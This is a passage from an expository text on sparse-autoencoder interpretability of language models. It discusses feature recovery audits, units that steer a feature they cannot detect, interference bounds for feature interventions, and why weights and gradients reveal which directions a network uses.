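Most recovered features passed, but some with cosine similarities above 0.999 failed. In an earlier run, the matching unit never activated for 17 of the 22 features in the poor SAE. The abstract describes this as up to 77% of recovered features, but only one of the 17 had reached the 0.90 threshold.

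All five failures in the table have the same cause. In the better SAE, for example, features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions, and a single unit covers both. The unit activates for feature 1 and affects that feature's output with a specificity of 535. It never activates for feature 8, so switching it off does nothing to feature 8, but giving it a negative value raises feature 8's output with a specificity of 310. The unit is therefore very effective for steering feature 8 even though it can't detect it, so anyone who wants to do both needs to test detection and steering separately.

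Bal also audited a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Only seven had a match, even at a lower threshold of 0.5, and the matching unit for one of them never activated. Seven matches are too few to estimate a failure rate. The concept directions were also estimates, each based on the difference between eight prompts about the concept and eight others.

A feature can affect the output differently in different prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang and Chatterjee, 2026) examined how interventions on SAE features change a model's logits across prompts. Few features had a consistent effect along one direction. The effects of features tied to fixed information, such as facts, tended to span a few directions, while those of features tied to context-dependent operations were mostly diffuse.

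### Keeping an intervention isolated

Intervening on one feature can also change how the network reads others. Suppose the network reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's column in the dictionary D, which has n columns dᵢ of length one. Adding δ to feature j changes the reading of every other feature k by δ dₖᵀdⱼ. If μ is the average squared dot product between different columns, the squared changes add up to δ²(n − 1)μ on average over j.

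Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use this to limit the error in the output. They assume that K features are active at random, with independent values of mean zero and variance σ², and that a matrix T converts the readings into the quantities that determine the output probabilities. The average squared difference between the intended and actual probabilities is then at most

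½ ‖T‖² (n − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²),

where ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a vector. Interference in the activations therefore matters only to the extent that T carries it to the output.

Making the columns more nearly perpendicular lowers this bound, but not to zero. For any dictionary, (n − 1)μ is at least n/d − 1, which is about 27 for the 65,536 features and 2,304 dimensions in the main experiment. Each unintended change is tiny, but their squares add up to at least 27 times the square of the intended change. The theorem alone therefore can't guarantee that an intervention is isolated.

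Miller and colleagues trained an SAE with a penalty on overlapping columns, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical problems. They then replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another, testing every ordered pair of 12 names in 30 word problems, or 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one, and accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly.

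This shows that researchers can train a network to work with directions that are easier to edit. It is not evidence about the original network's features, because the fine-tuning adapted the model to the SAE. Isolation was also easy in this task, since changing a name does not alter the arithmetic.

### What the activations leave out

The information missing from the activations is in the weights that read them, the nonlinearity that follows, and the gradients of the output. Bal's opposite pairs illustrate the first two. If a₈ = −a₁, then x depends on these features only through s₁ − s₈, so the pair is statistically a single source. But, ignoring the biases and the other features, one output of the toy network applies a ReLU to s₁ − s₈ and another applies it to s₈ − s₁. We can therefore see from the weights and the ReLU that the network distinguishes two variables where the activations contain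 one source.

The ReLU also limits which rotations we can apply without changing what the network computes. If we replace x by Qx and the next layer's weights W by WQᵀ, where Q is any rotation, the neurons' inputs do not change, since WQᵀQx = Wx. But we can't rotate those inputs freely before the ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each input separately. The rows of W are therefore meaningful directions even if the activations are Gaussian and the sources are not identifiable.

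Weights can predict what a feature does. Cho and colleagues selected 2,872 LlamaScope features only by how closely their dictionary directions matched the embedding of one token. Every feature activated on its predicted token at least once in the test texts, and removing the feature lowered that token's logit in 88.3% of cases. This drop in the logit is better evidence of learned use than the match with an embedding, which is weak evidence because random networks also have single-token features.

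Gradients extend this to later layers. If g is the gradient of some output with respect to x, removing feature i from an input changes that output by approximately

−sᵢ gᵀaᵢ.

The activations determine sᵢ and may identify aᵢ, but the gradient g depends on the rest of the network. A prediction based on the gradient is only accurate for small changes. The gradient through a neuron that the ReLU has switched off is zero, even if a larger change would switch the neuron on, so researchers still need interventions to check the prediction. Averaging gradients into a Fisher matrix also reintroduces the rotation problem that covariance has.

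Some SAEs use this extra information during training. Heap and colleagues cite end-to-end SAEs, which aim to find functionally important features, and Jacobian SAEs, which aim to make both the activations and the computation between them sparse.

### Why a quiet direction can matter

A direction with low variance and low kurtosis can have a large effect if later weights amplify it. Add a third coordinate u to the running example, a Gaussian variable with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its variance is 0.0025 and its excess kurtosis is zero. Now let a neuron in the next layer have weights (1, −1, 100), so that its input is

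2s₁ + 100u.

The first term has variance 4 and the second has variance 25, so u accounts for 86% of the variance in the neuron's input. But PCA ranks u last, a search for non-Gaussian directions misses it, and an SAE that ignored it could still explain 99.96% of the variance of x. We can tell that u matters only by looking at the weight of 100.

Variance is a poor guide to whether the network uses a direction, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we halve the activations along a direction and double the weights that read it, the network computes the same function, but the variance along that direction falls to a quarter. Kurtosis does not depend on scale, but it describes the shape of a variable's distribution, which does not tell us what the network does with the variable. A network might well use a variable that changes a little on every input, such as a measure of its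 confidence.

Conversely, a method can recover a feature that a neuron doesn't use. In the same example, s₂ is as sparse as s₁ and easy to recover, but it has no effect on this neuron.

### How strong is the evidence from statistical recovery?

We can expect some overlap between a network's statistical sources and the variables it uses, because earlier layers compute many of the variables in an activation vector. A neuron's output multiplied by its outgoing weights is a variable times a fixed direction, which is how a feature is defined. Training may also remove what the network doesn't need when space is limited, as when Bal's toy network dropped its ten least important features. The ablations of single-token features confirm that many recovered directions affect the output of real language models.

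But the toy network's only task was to reproduce its features, so it used every feature it kept. A language model may carry information that it never uses or uses only in combination with other features. Single-token features are the simplest case, and Cho and colleagues expect comparisons of more complex features to be at least as unstable.

A test result is stronger evidence that the network uses a direction when directions it doesn't use would rarely give the same result. An interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence when SAEs with random constraints score 0.87. If intervening on one feature changes the output in a specific way, that is much stronger evidence, though only for the kind of intervention tested. Bal recommends repeating such tests whenever an SAE is retrained, starting with the easiest, checking whether the unit activates at all when the feature is present.
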